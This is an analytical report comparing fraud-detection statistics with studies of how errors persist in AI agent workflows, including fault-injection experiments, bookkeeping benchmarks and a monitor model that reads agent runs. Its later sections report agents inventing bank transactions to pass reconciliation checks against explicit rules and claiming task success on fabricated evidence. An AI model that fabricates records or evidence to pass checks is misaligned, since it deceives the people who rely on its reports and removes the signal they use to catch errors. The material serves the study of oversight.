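Fraud investigators have collected far more data on detection times than regulators have. Since 1996, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, has studied fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organizations. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

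The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, but 22% lasted more than two years and 5% more than five. These durations are partly estimates. More frauds lasted 19 to 24 months (13%) than 13 to 18 (9%), probably because some investigators rounded to two years. The median fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 by 2022 and has stayed there.

False expense claims went undetected for a median of 18 months and thefts of cash on hand for 9, although both typically cost the organization about $2,000 a month. Anyone can count the cash in a drawer and compare it with the record, but for an expense claim the company usually has only the receipts that the employee handed in. This difference fits the idea that an independent source shortens the delay, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the seniority of the thief.

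Deliberately misstated accounts lasted longest, with a median of 24 months. The company publishes corrected accounts, known as a restatement, later still, because someone must first work out the right figures. Only 6% of the cases involved this kind of fraud, and the study does not cover restatements that follow honest mistakes. The 24-month median is therefore a poor guide to how long an unintended error stays in published accounts.

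The study also records how each fraud first came to light.

| What exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
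| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |

Tips have been the most common way frauds were detected in every edition. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. External audits exposed only 2% of the frauds, even though 83% of the organizations had their accounts audited. These audits are meant to check whether the accounts as a whole are reliable, and the median loss of $104,000 may be too small to affect that.

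Frauds detected through reconciliation had lasted a median of 8 months, four months less than those detected through tips. That is still slow, given that many companies reconcile their accounts every month. In a typical case, several reconciliations must have missed the fraud before one exposed it, unless the organization had not been reconciling the account at all. Some of those reconciliations may have been false, because in 7% of all cases the perpetrator had forced or altered one.

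### Why the figures do not show what a control achieves

Each detection method in the table finds different frauds, so an organization would not necessarily halve its detection time by replacing tips with surveillance. Police often learn of a fraud after the organization has failed to notice it for years, so the cases they detect are already old. Automated monitoring finds frauds that leave a trace in the data, and some of these might have come to light quickly anyway. Some of the smaller percentages are also based on a few dozen cases at most.

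The ACFE also compared organizations that had a given control at the time of the fraud with organizations that did not. The last two columns below show how common each control was among smaller and larger organizations in the study.

| Control | Median months with it | Median months without it | Have it: under 100 employees | Have it: 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 | 16 | 16% | 52% |
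| Proactive data monitoring | 9 | 16 | 17% | 58% |
| Management review | 10 | 18 | 41% | 79% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8 | 12 | 8% | 32% |
| Code of conduct | 12 | 18 | 57% | 95% |
| Internal audit department | 12 | 18 | 38% | 92% |
| Hotline | 12 | 17 | 24% | 85% |
| External audit of the accounts | 12 | 15 | 51% | 91% |
| Employee support programs | 12 | 12 | 23% | 73% |

Organizations with a code of conduct found frauds six months sooner than those without one, the same difference as for an internal audit department. A code involves no checking of records, though it may encourage some employees to report a colleague. A more likely explanation for much of the difference is that organizations with a code also have auditors, hotlines and data monitoring. The figures for every other control have the same problem, since an organization with surprise audits, for example, probably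 has most of the other controls as well.

Organization size may explain part of the differences, because each control in the table is much more common in larger organizations. Larger organizations also have more people who might notice a fraud, and they experience a different mix of frauds. Industry may matter too. The 439 cases in banking and financial services had a median duration of 8 months, the same as for all organizations with surprise audits. If banks hold more surprise audits than other organizations, other features of banking may partly explain the shorter durations credited to the audits.

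Frauds also lasted longer when the perpetrator ranked higher, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. The ACFE separated its results by rank for one control, fraud awareness training. Organizations with training found employee frauds in 8 months instead of 12, manager frauds in 12 instead of 15, and owner frauds in 18 instead of 24. Differences in rank therefore can't explain the whole advantage of training, though differences in the organizations' size or other controls still might.

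Like an incident log, the sample also leaves out cases that nobody has discovered yet. A new control could make detection look slower at first. If an organization starts monitoring its data and finds three frauds that had been running for six years, they count in the statistics as very long cases, even though they would have run longer without the monitoring.

The ACFE mostly writes that controls are "associated with" faster detection, which is accurate, but it also calls surprise audits, management review and data monitoring the most effective controls. An experiment could test whether surprise audits speed up detection. A company with 200 branches could choose 100 of them at random for surprise audits and compare how long frauds and errors lasted before anyone found them. It would have to search all the branches equally thoroughly at the end, or the branches without audits would seem to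 have fewer problems.

### How far an agent's error resembles a fraud

People who commit fraud usually try to hide it. Only 11% of the ACFE's cases involved no concealment. The perpetrator created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. If an employee forges an invoice for $7,300 and enters it in the ledger, comparing the ledger with the invoice shows nothing wrong. If step 1 misreads a genuine invoice for $1,300, the scan still shows the correct amount, and the same comparison finds the error immediately. In this respect, agents' errors should be easier to detect than fraud.

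A fraudster can also adapt to a check. Someone who knows that the auditor comes in December can put the cash back in November, and someone who knows that payments above $10,000 need a second signature can steal $9,000 at a time. This is presumably one reason for surprise audits. Whether an agent misreads an invoice does not depend on when the next audit is due, and the wrong amount may well set off an alert. For ordinary agent errors, the frequency and independence of a check should therefore matter more than its unpredictability.

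However, much of what exposes fraud is missing when an agent makes a mistake. More than half of the tips came from employees, and 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, such as an unusually close relationship with a vendor or a refusal to take vacations. Colleagues can notice such behavior without looking at the accounts. An agent that misreads a typeface shows no such signs. If agents also replace some of the people who used to handle the invoices, fewer employees will be able to notice that a supplier's bill looks odd.

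Customers and vendors could still complain, but in the ACFE's data their tips exposed at most 14% of all frauds. They might complain more often about agents' errors, because an honest mistake can favor either side. A supplier who is owed $7,300 and receives $1,300 will call within weeks, but one who is overpaid by the same amount has less reason to hurry. A company that relied on complaints would therefore find its underpayments much sooner than its overpayments, and might wrongly conclude that the agent mostly underpays.

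The two kinds of duration also differ slightly, because the ACFE counts from the start of a scheme, which may consist of many thefts. If someone steals the same amount every month for a year, the average theft is about six months old when the scheme comes to light. Each theft also gives the organization another chance to notice. A persistent fault in an agent, such as misreading one supplier's invoice layout, resembles such a scheme. But a single misread invoice could stay in the ledger for longer than a typical fraud lasts, because nothing draws attention to it again.

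The 12-month median therefore cannot predict how long agents' errors will go unnoticed, which could be longer or shorter. The comparison with fraud is closer when an agent fabricates evidence, as agents fabricated figures in Dubey's tests. An agent that makes up a missing receipt or a reason for a break does not have a thief's motive, but its false record supports the error, so the person checking its work faces the same difficulty as with a forged document. The protection against forged reconciliations should therefore work here too. The bank sends its statement directly to whoever does the reconciliation, and the agent that keeps the ledger cannot edit it.

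## Experiments that plant errors in agent workflows

Accountants and fraud investigators usually have to reconstruct when an error began, and their records leave out the errors that nobody found. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors themselves, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, describes how experimenters introduce a fault at a chosen point and observe what happens downstream. They know exactly when the error began, and they can count it even if nobody detects it. However, planted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own. Most of these experiments also measure how long an error survives in steps rather than hours, since a whole run may last less than a minute.

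### One false figure, four agents

Singh and Pawar planted errors in a workflow much like the invoice company's, with four agents working in sequence. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. The agents answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about real filings. A program falsified two or three of the researcher's figures per question, 346 in all, before they reached the analyst. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

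The paper illustrates what can happen next with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what the company sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs have risen by 8.3% in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which does not have the company's filings, approves the report and calls it well structured.

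Checking the claim takes more information at each step. Anyone with the filing can correct the $71.2 billion at a glance. To check the 8.3%, they also need the previous year's costs and have to repeat the calculation. The supply chain explanation may even be true of Boeing in general, so disproving it would take real research. The error can still be traced because the writer mentions the $71.2 billion, which would not be possible if the report had kept only the supply chain explanation.

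Singh and Pawar tested two detectors on every agent's output. One was the language model GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct answers. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors found by the model judge | Errors found by the program | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
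| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the step where the analyst turns raw figures into calculations. The reviewer made little difference because it mostly edits. The detectors caught 37 of the false figures only in the researcher's output, so a check one step later would have missed them.

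The paper gives only one possible cause of the decline, that later agents disguise the error. The error may also disappear, because a short report has no room for every figure. In a later experiment without any checks, 39% of the false figures were no longer in the final report, so no detector could have found them there. Singh and Pawar count the 23.7% of errors that neither detector found at the end as having survived, which is too many if some had been dropped. But a dropped figure can also leave a false conclusion behind, which a search for the figure would miss. The table therefore can't show how many harmful errors went unnoticed.

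Using a stronger model as the judge helps somewhat. Given the researcher's output, Meta's Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest model tested, found 87.0%. Even Qwen missed about one in seven false dollar amounts, though it found nearly all the false percentages. A shift of several points often makes a percentage look absurd, while a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. The paper doesn't report how often the judges would flag correct figures, and a judge that flagged every figure would have found all the errors.

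### Boundary checks and an end check

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the workflow, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash running all four agents. The first version had no checks. The second had an end check, in which the number-matching program examined only the final report. The third had boundary checks, in which the program examined the output at each of the three handoffs and passed a note with its corrections to the next agent.

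| | No check | End check | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the correct figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The boundary checks needed no language model and added about 0.9 seconds per run. They caught 266 of the 346 false figures and raised one false alarm. In 87 of the 266 cases, however, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it, which left a gap in the report. Giving agents the correct figure directly, instead of a note with instructions to use it, might prevent this.

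These gaps probably explain part of the lower quality score. The score measures only internal consistency, so a coherent report about a false number can score higher than an accurate one with something missing. Some of the difference may also be chance. Reports with boundary checks scored only 0.23 points lower than those with no check, while reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher, even though that check could not change them.

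### Why the survival formula is too optimistic

Singh and Pawar propose a formula for the share of errors that survive in a chain of *n* agents with a check at each handoff. If *s*₁ is the chance that an error escapes the check at the first handoff, *s*₂ the chance at the second, and so on, then

share surviving = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁.

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If they missed errors independently, 10.6% would escape all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but the measured share was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to figures that the program could not match because an agent had rounded them or written them in another unit.

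That is probably part of the answer, but a more basic problem is that multiplying the three numbers assumes that an error missed by one check is no more likely than other errors to be missed by the next. The formula for periodic checks makes the same assumption. If it were true here, the last two checks would have caught 57% of the errors that the first one missed. They caught about 6%, because all three checks together found 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone. All three applied the same rule to the same reference values, so a figure in a format that the program can't read would probably escape every time.

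23.1% of the errors got past all three checks, more than twice the 10.6% that the formula predicted. Only 16.2% remained at the end because, as in the version without checks, some figures dropped out of the text along the way. The prediction came fairly close to this final share partly by luck. A company that used the formula to plan a longer workflow could badly overestimate how much each extra check would help.

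The escape rate of 89.3% at the last handoff is also misleading, because it appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, including those already corrected. Only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the writer's output, so the last check could hardly have caught more than a quarter. It caught 10.7%, or roughly four in ten of those that remained. Singh and Pawar take the escape rate to mean that almost 90% of errors can't be recovered once they are part of a narrative, but in the workflow without corrections, the same kind of program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text.

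The paper advises companies to add a check at the first handoff before adding any others. This is sensible, because the figures there are still in the same form as in the source. But the study did not test that check alone. With all three checks, the analyst's output contained 70.2% of the false figures, compared with 92.2% without checks. The first check produced this improvement of 22 percentage points, which is about half of the final improvement of 44.5 points. Most of the rest appeared in the writer's output, and may have come from the second check or from a delayed effect of the first check's correction notes. Running the workflow with only the first check would show which.

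### Does timing matter most?

Singh and Pawar's comparison can't support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the checks differed in more than timing. The boundary checks could pass corrections on, while the end check could only record that the finished report was wrong. The 58.4% and the 60.7% therefore both come from workflows in which nothing corrected the errors, and the small difference between them is not evidence about late checks.

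The earlier test of the two detectors gives a fairer estimate. With the same reference values, the program found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final output. Waiting until the end therefore lowered detection substantially, by about 25 percentage points, but a final check that found two thirds of the errors could still be very useful if someone acted on the result.

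*FinBalance* (2026), a test of bookkeeping from several documents, shows that a late check can work well if it sends the result back with details of what is wrong. In 45 cases, Google's Gemini had made the correct accounting entries but reported a wrong balance sheet. A program calculated the balance sheet from the entries, showed the model how far off each section was and let it revise its answer once. The revision was correct in 84.4% of the cases, compared with only 28.9% when the program instead chose the best of three drafts. The conditions were favorable because the model's own entries were right and it could start again from them. If a company that processes invoices has thrown away the scan, a late check can't give the model a comparable starting point.

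More importantly, the boundary checks need reference values that a company may not have. The number-matching program in Singh and Pawar's tests had the known answers, supporting passages from the filings and the researcher's text from before the errors were planted. A company that already had reliable amounts for all its invoices would not need an agent to extract them. It might have purchase orders for some invoices, or it could have a different model reread each scan, but the purchase orders would leave some errors uncovered and the second model might misread the same typeface. The reduction from 60.7% to 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case than to what a typical company should expect.

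The agents also ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models that were already old when the paper came out. A stronger model might question a suspicious figure in the analyst role, or explain it more convincingly in the writer role. The planted errors were fairly large, and Singh and Pawar expect their checks to catch fewer errors below 5%, which may be common in practice.

The study does show that an early check needs less information than a late one. The best place for the invoice company's check is right after step 1, while the scan is still available and before anyone has paid the bill.

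### Errors in other arrangements of agents

Agents can work one after another, or several can work on the same task in parallel, debate their answers or report to a coordinator. Whether these other arrangements help depends largely on whether the error reaches one agent or all of them.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of agents that answered questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran the test with three Qwen models. When one agent received the false information, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When all the agents that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Other agents can outvote or correct a misinformed agent, but they have no basis for doing so if they have read the same false statement.

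The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were planted, but it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was false. The drop also varied with the arrangement. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents have many links between them, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback. These are single comparisons at low accuracy, so they don't show that feedback is generally safer. In the invoice workflow, every later step depends on what step 1 extracts, so a misread amount is a shared error, and adding more agents after step 1 would offer little protection.

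To test ways of finding the source of a fault, Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from the changes in all the agents' output. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right 43% of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from upstream before picking raised that to 77% and cut the false-positive rate from 23% to 5%. An error is often most visible at a different step from the one where it began. However, the method requires a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which a company that has just discovered a strange figure in its accounts may not have.

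More links between agents can also spread an error further. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), researchers made one agent give wrong answers and gradually removed links between the agents. The group's final answer suffered most when every agent was connected to every other. A simple chain reduced the effect by up to 19%. This doesn't make Singh and Pawar's chain safe, because agents that answer a question together can presumably work out the answer themselves, whereas an analyst given a false cost figure has no other source for it.

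*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents' own errors rather than planted ones. It compared five arrangements of agents, each with the same computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Average turns | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
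| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and some debate | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |
| Coordinator who checks the other agents' work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which they estimated from the text of the recorded runs. It does not mean 17 times as many task failures. A single agent already failed at 53.4% of the tasks, so no arrangement could fail more than 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that, if errors are independent, a group of *n* agents working on separate parts of a task can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent, and Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main comparison. They report that groups failed at only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The success rates in the table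 give a ratio of 1.2 for the independent agents and about 1.0 for the other groups. The amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included the other features of each arrangement.

A single agent left out facts it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and adding a coordinator reduced this to 8.3%. Numerical errors fell much less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% to 18.3%. A second agent can notice a missing fact by reading the work, but it may need the source to notice a wrong number. The coordinator also took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several generations old, so the exact rates will have changed.

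### Closing the books month after month

The task in each of these experiments ends with one answer, but in real bookkeeping each month's closing balance becomes the next month's opening balance. AccountingBench, released in July 2025 by the New York research team Penrose, tests what happens to errors when work carries over in this way. Agents had to close a real software company's books every month by recording and classifying its transactions and reconciling its accounts. They worked from a year of payment, card, payroll and bank data, according to a copy of the team's Hacker News announcement on the site frontpage. Nobody planted any errors, but the correct balances were known because accountants had closed the same books.

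After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants'. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), quoting Penrose, reports that the balances were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The team's chart of the results shows the best of three runs for each model, so an average run was presumably worse.

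Members of the team explained in the Hacker News discussion how one error led to another. The 15% alone would not prove this, since new errors of 1% a month, always in the same direction, would add up to 12% after a year. The first month began with clean balances and eight months of past transactions to use as a model. In later months, an agent might find that the opening balance of a bank account differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Unable to make sense of this, it tended either to do nothing or to enter the new transactions without removing duplicates, so the next month began with an even worse balance. An error that stays in the books can thus make later errors more likely and harder to tell apart, and counting the days until detection does not measure this harm.

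Forgetting was probably not the main cause. The team cleared each agent's working memory every month, but the agent could look up its earlier decisions and comments.

The agents nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. When a balance did not match, some invented a transaction for the missing amount or used an unrelated one. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The instructions explicitly prohibited this. A team member said that the prohibition made the practice less frequent at first, but that the models eventually ignored the rule.

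Here the waits for evidence and for a signal were short, because the bank statement contradicted the ledger and the check reported the difference. The agent received the signal and then removed it. To anyone who looked only at whether the accounts reconciled, the failure would have been silent, and harder to suspect than if there had been no reconciliation, because the difference seemed to have an explanation. An agent that has to pass a check before it can continue may adapt to the check, much as a fraudster would.

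The check compared only balances, which made it easier for an invented payment to go unnoticed. If it had also required every ledger entry to match a line on the bank statement, the payment would have stood out, since the bank had no record of it. The company could also have a person or a separate program approve any entry that an agent makes after a failed reconciliation. There should be few such entries, and invented transactions are most likely to be among them.

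### Have newer models done better?

The models that did best on AccountingBench, Claude 4 and Grok 4, date from 2025. Penrose does not appear to have published results for newer models.

The nearest substitute is APEX-Accounting, the test by Benchek and colleagues described earlier, in which nine newer models attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 completely solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but no model completely solved more than 2.6% in all eight attempts. Although the tasks were chosen to be hard, the difference suggests that a correct result one month is weak evidence that the same agent will do the same job correctly the next month.

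APEX-Accounting can't show whether errors accumulate, because every task starts with a company's records frozen at the end of a month, so an agent's mistakes never carry over into the next month. It does suggest that newer models can still lose track of a discrepancy they have found. Mercor, the company behind the test, reports in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model might correctly identify a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of its final accounting entry or contradict it.

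Researchers could combine the two approaches to measure directly how long an error goes unnoticed. They could plant one known error in the January books, let an agent close each month until December, and record when the agent first mentions the error, when it corrects the error and whether it covers it up.

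## Studies of recorded agent runs

Logs of ordinary agent runs record every command the agents gave and every result that came back, and they contain errors that nobody planted. Annotators read each log from beginning to end and mark where the run went wrong, so the starting point of an error is a matter of judgement.

### Three moments in a failed run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined agents that write code and run programs through a command line. Seven models, each in three harnesses, attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line problems. An automatic test at the end of each run checked whether the agent had solved the task, and 1,184 of the 1,794 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations marking three moments in the failed runs, and two people then reviewed every failed run and settled the labels.

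| Moment | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determines the eventual failure | 7 |
| Loss of recovery | The agent never gets back on track after this point | 12 |
| First visible sign | Something in the log first shows that the run has gone wrong | 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error tended to occur early but show no sign until more than halfway through the run.

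The median window in which an agent could recover was one step. In 39% of the runs there was no window, while 239 runs (20%) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Subtracting one median from the other gives a window of five steps, but a difference between two medians can be far from the typical difference within one run. Zhao and colleagues put the delay between the error and the first sign at about ten steps, apparently also by comparing medians. The median of 16 covers only runs in which a sign appeared, so it leaves out failures that showed no sign before the run ended.

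"Loss of recovery" means only that the agent itself did not recover. A stronger model or a person might have saved some of these runs at the same step. The one-step window therefore describes these agents better than it describes the time a company has to intervene.

Steps also can't be converted into hours, because listing some files takes a second and training a model can take all day. Wang and colleagues report both steps and time for one run, the one with the renamed "Alex Turner" account, in which the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 13 seconds each. At that pace, the nine steps from 7 to 16 would take about two minutes. On a benchmark, a test exposes the failure as soon as the run ends, but a company often has no such test. Most of the time before the company notices an error may therefore come after the agent has finished, and none of the studies of recorded runs follows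 an error that far.

### The folder that the agent never entered

In one run, an agent based on GPT-5 had to build a website in a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this for success. It was still in the folder where it had started.
2. At step 6, it ran two Git commands, one to show the current branch (the version it was working on) and one to create a new branch. Again nothing appeared. The agent began to build the site in the wrong folder, and the annotators marked recovery as lost.
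3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site without a single error message.
4. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git returned an error because the folder was not one.

The error lasted 21 steps before any visible sign of it appeared. A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so the agent could not have told from the output at step 2 whether the change had worked. A command that prints the name of the current folder would have shown this at step 3. The missing output from the Git commands at step 6 was a fainter clue, because those commands normally print the branch name when they work, but the annotators did not count it as a sign.

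In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it, or never checked an assumption. In 33%, it lacked the knowledge or ability. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. One agent saw a message that the program sudo was not installed, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and created the folder somewhere else.

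### A monitor that reads along

Zhao and colleagues tested whether another model could have caught these failures in time. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and decide whether the run was already past recovery. They used 2,659 such excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time. But when given only the task's name, it detected 18.2% of the cases in which recovery was lost. Adding the task's main requirements raised this recall to 28.8%, though the gain depended on the kind of error.

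| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of ability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

The monitor hardly needed the requirements to detect problems in the environment, because these show in the agent's behavior. But an agent that ignores a requirement can look competent to anyone who does not know about it. Likewise, the agent's handling of the misread repair bill would look orderly to a monitor without the scan.

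The monitor gave almost no advance warning. The median alarm came at the moment recovery became impossible, and only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures triggered an earlier one. A late alarm can still help in a workflow, because it can keep the result from reaching the next step.

The precision of 82% would probably be lower in practice, because half of the runs in the test had failed. If 50 of a company's 1,000 runs were beyond recovery, the monitor would flag 14 of them at a recall of 28.8%. It raised false alarms early in 2% to 3% of successful runs. If that rate applied to the other 950 runs, it would also flag 19 to 29 of those, and more than half of its alarms would be false.

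### What agents do once a run is lost

Few agents stopped when they could no longer succeed. The annotators classified each failed run by the activity that took up most of the steps after that point.

| Main activity after recovery was lost | Share of failed runs | Share of all remaining steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
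| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the cause. They spent more steps on that repair than any other group spent on any single activity.

Fabrication was more widespread than the table suggests, because it often accompanied another activity. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed results or completion and backed the claim with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so it was mostly a reaction to failure rather than its cause. The agents that invented transactions to close the books on AccountingBench behaved similarly. False reports of success therefore tend to appear in the runs where people downstream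 most need a warning. The next step in the workflow should check a claim of completion against something the agent did not write, such as the actual contents of a folder.

Errors were also common in runs that succeeded. In 71% of them the agent made at least one error and corrected it. Recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), so a lack of signals does not account for the difference in outcomes. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, and in only 37% of the failed ones before the chance to recover was lost. This gap is partly a result of how the groups are defined, because an agent that recovers has usually responded to something. Also, in many failed runs the agent had only a step or two in which to respond.

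### Evidence that no agent used

Wang and colleagues began by analysing 95 failed multi-agent runs, which show in more detail how evidence was ignored. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failures in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The other seven come from the collection behind MAST, a classification of the ways multi-agent systems fail.

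In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those (88%) agents had that evidence and did not act on it. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The two teams looked for different things, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the late signs in the coding runs. Zhao and colleagues marked the first visible sign of failure, such as an error message. Wang and colleagues counted any observation or message that contradicted the agent's belief. They might have counted the missing branch name in the repository run as evidence. If so, a reader who knows what to compare can see many errors that seem invisible for ten steps.

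Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, but only four responses removed even part of the error, and none removed all of it.

For each run, the study also lists the controls that could have observed the error and reached the part of the system that contained it. The middle column below counts every control that seemed able to do both, and the last column counts only the most direct one.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
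|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 runs (74%) | 11 |
| Task, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error is a common safeguard, but it would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the error because it came from the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop.

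These figures are judgements, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Claude made them, as it did all the annotations, after reading each run to its end. It therefore knew that the run had failed, which a judge checking a run in progress would not. It also favored a control that another language model could carry out, and may have overrated it. The live monitor, a real test of something similar, recognized fewer than 29% of the lost runs. The tasks and the question put to the model were different, but 74% is probably closer to an upper limit than to what a company would achieve.

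A text search of all the Who&When logs, done independently of the annotation, showed that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 runs from one system. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In the collection, 21 of these 25 runs are labelled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator. Such an answer would look like any other to a downstream step, and an investigator who examined only the agents would look for the fault in the wrong place.

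### Why automatic diagnosis points too late

Companies will want to know where a failure began, but few people have time to read hundreds of steps. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to search the log for the earliest decisive error. The tool starts from the failed test, hides most of the program output and opens hidden parts when needed. It identified the exact step in 52.0% of 102 failed coding runs that people had annotated, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

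When the tool was wrong, it pointed to a step after the actual error in 81% of cases, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. Depending on the model it used, the tool found 19% to 26% of the errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% of those in the middle.

When an error occurs in the middle of a run, the tool can compare the steps before it with those after it. An error near the beginning leaves almost no correct steps for comparison, because everything afterwards rests on the same false idea. A flawed plan may also leave no trace until the agent acts on it, and the tool then identifies the action as the error. If software dates the onset of an error 14 steps too late, the recorded delay before detection is 14 steps too short. This problem is worst for early errors, which seem to be typical.

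*TrajAudit* also checks the human labels. In 30 of the runs, the annotators replaced the step they had marked with a correct one and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded. There was no comparison group of uncorrected reruns, so luck may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain every success. Correcting an error where it starts therefore works well if someone finds it. The result may not extend to messier failures, because the team had kept only runs that failed exactly one test.

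General-purpose models did worse at finding where errors began. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six large models to identify the first mistake in long runs. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on command-line tasks. Counting answers within three steps of the first mistake as correct raised the best results to about 50%.

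The paper describes telling whether a run failed at all as an easier task. The models' scores on it look better, but they are weak evidence that the models can recognize a failed run. On command-line tasks, the models reached F1 scores (precision and recall combined) of 82% to 88%. Labeling every run a failure would have scored 86%, because 541 of the 721 runs had failed. On software repair, where about half of the runs had failed, the same approach would have scored 68%, and only one of the six models did better.

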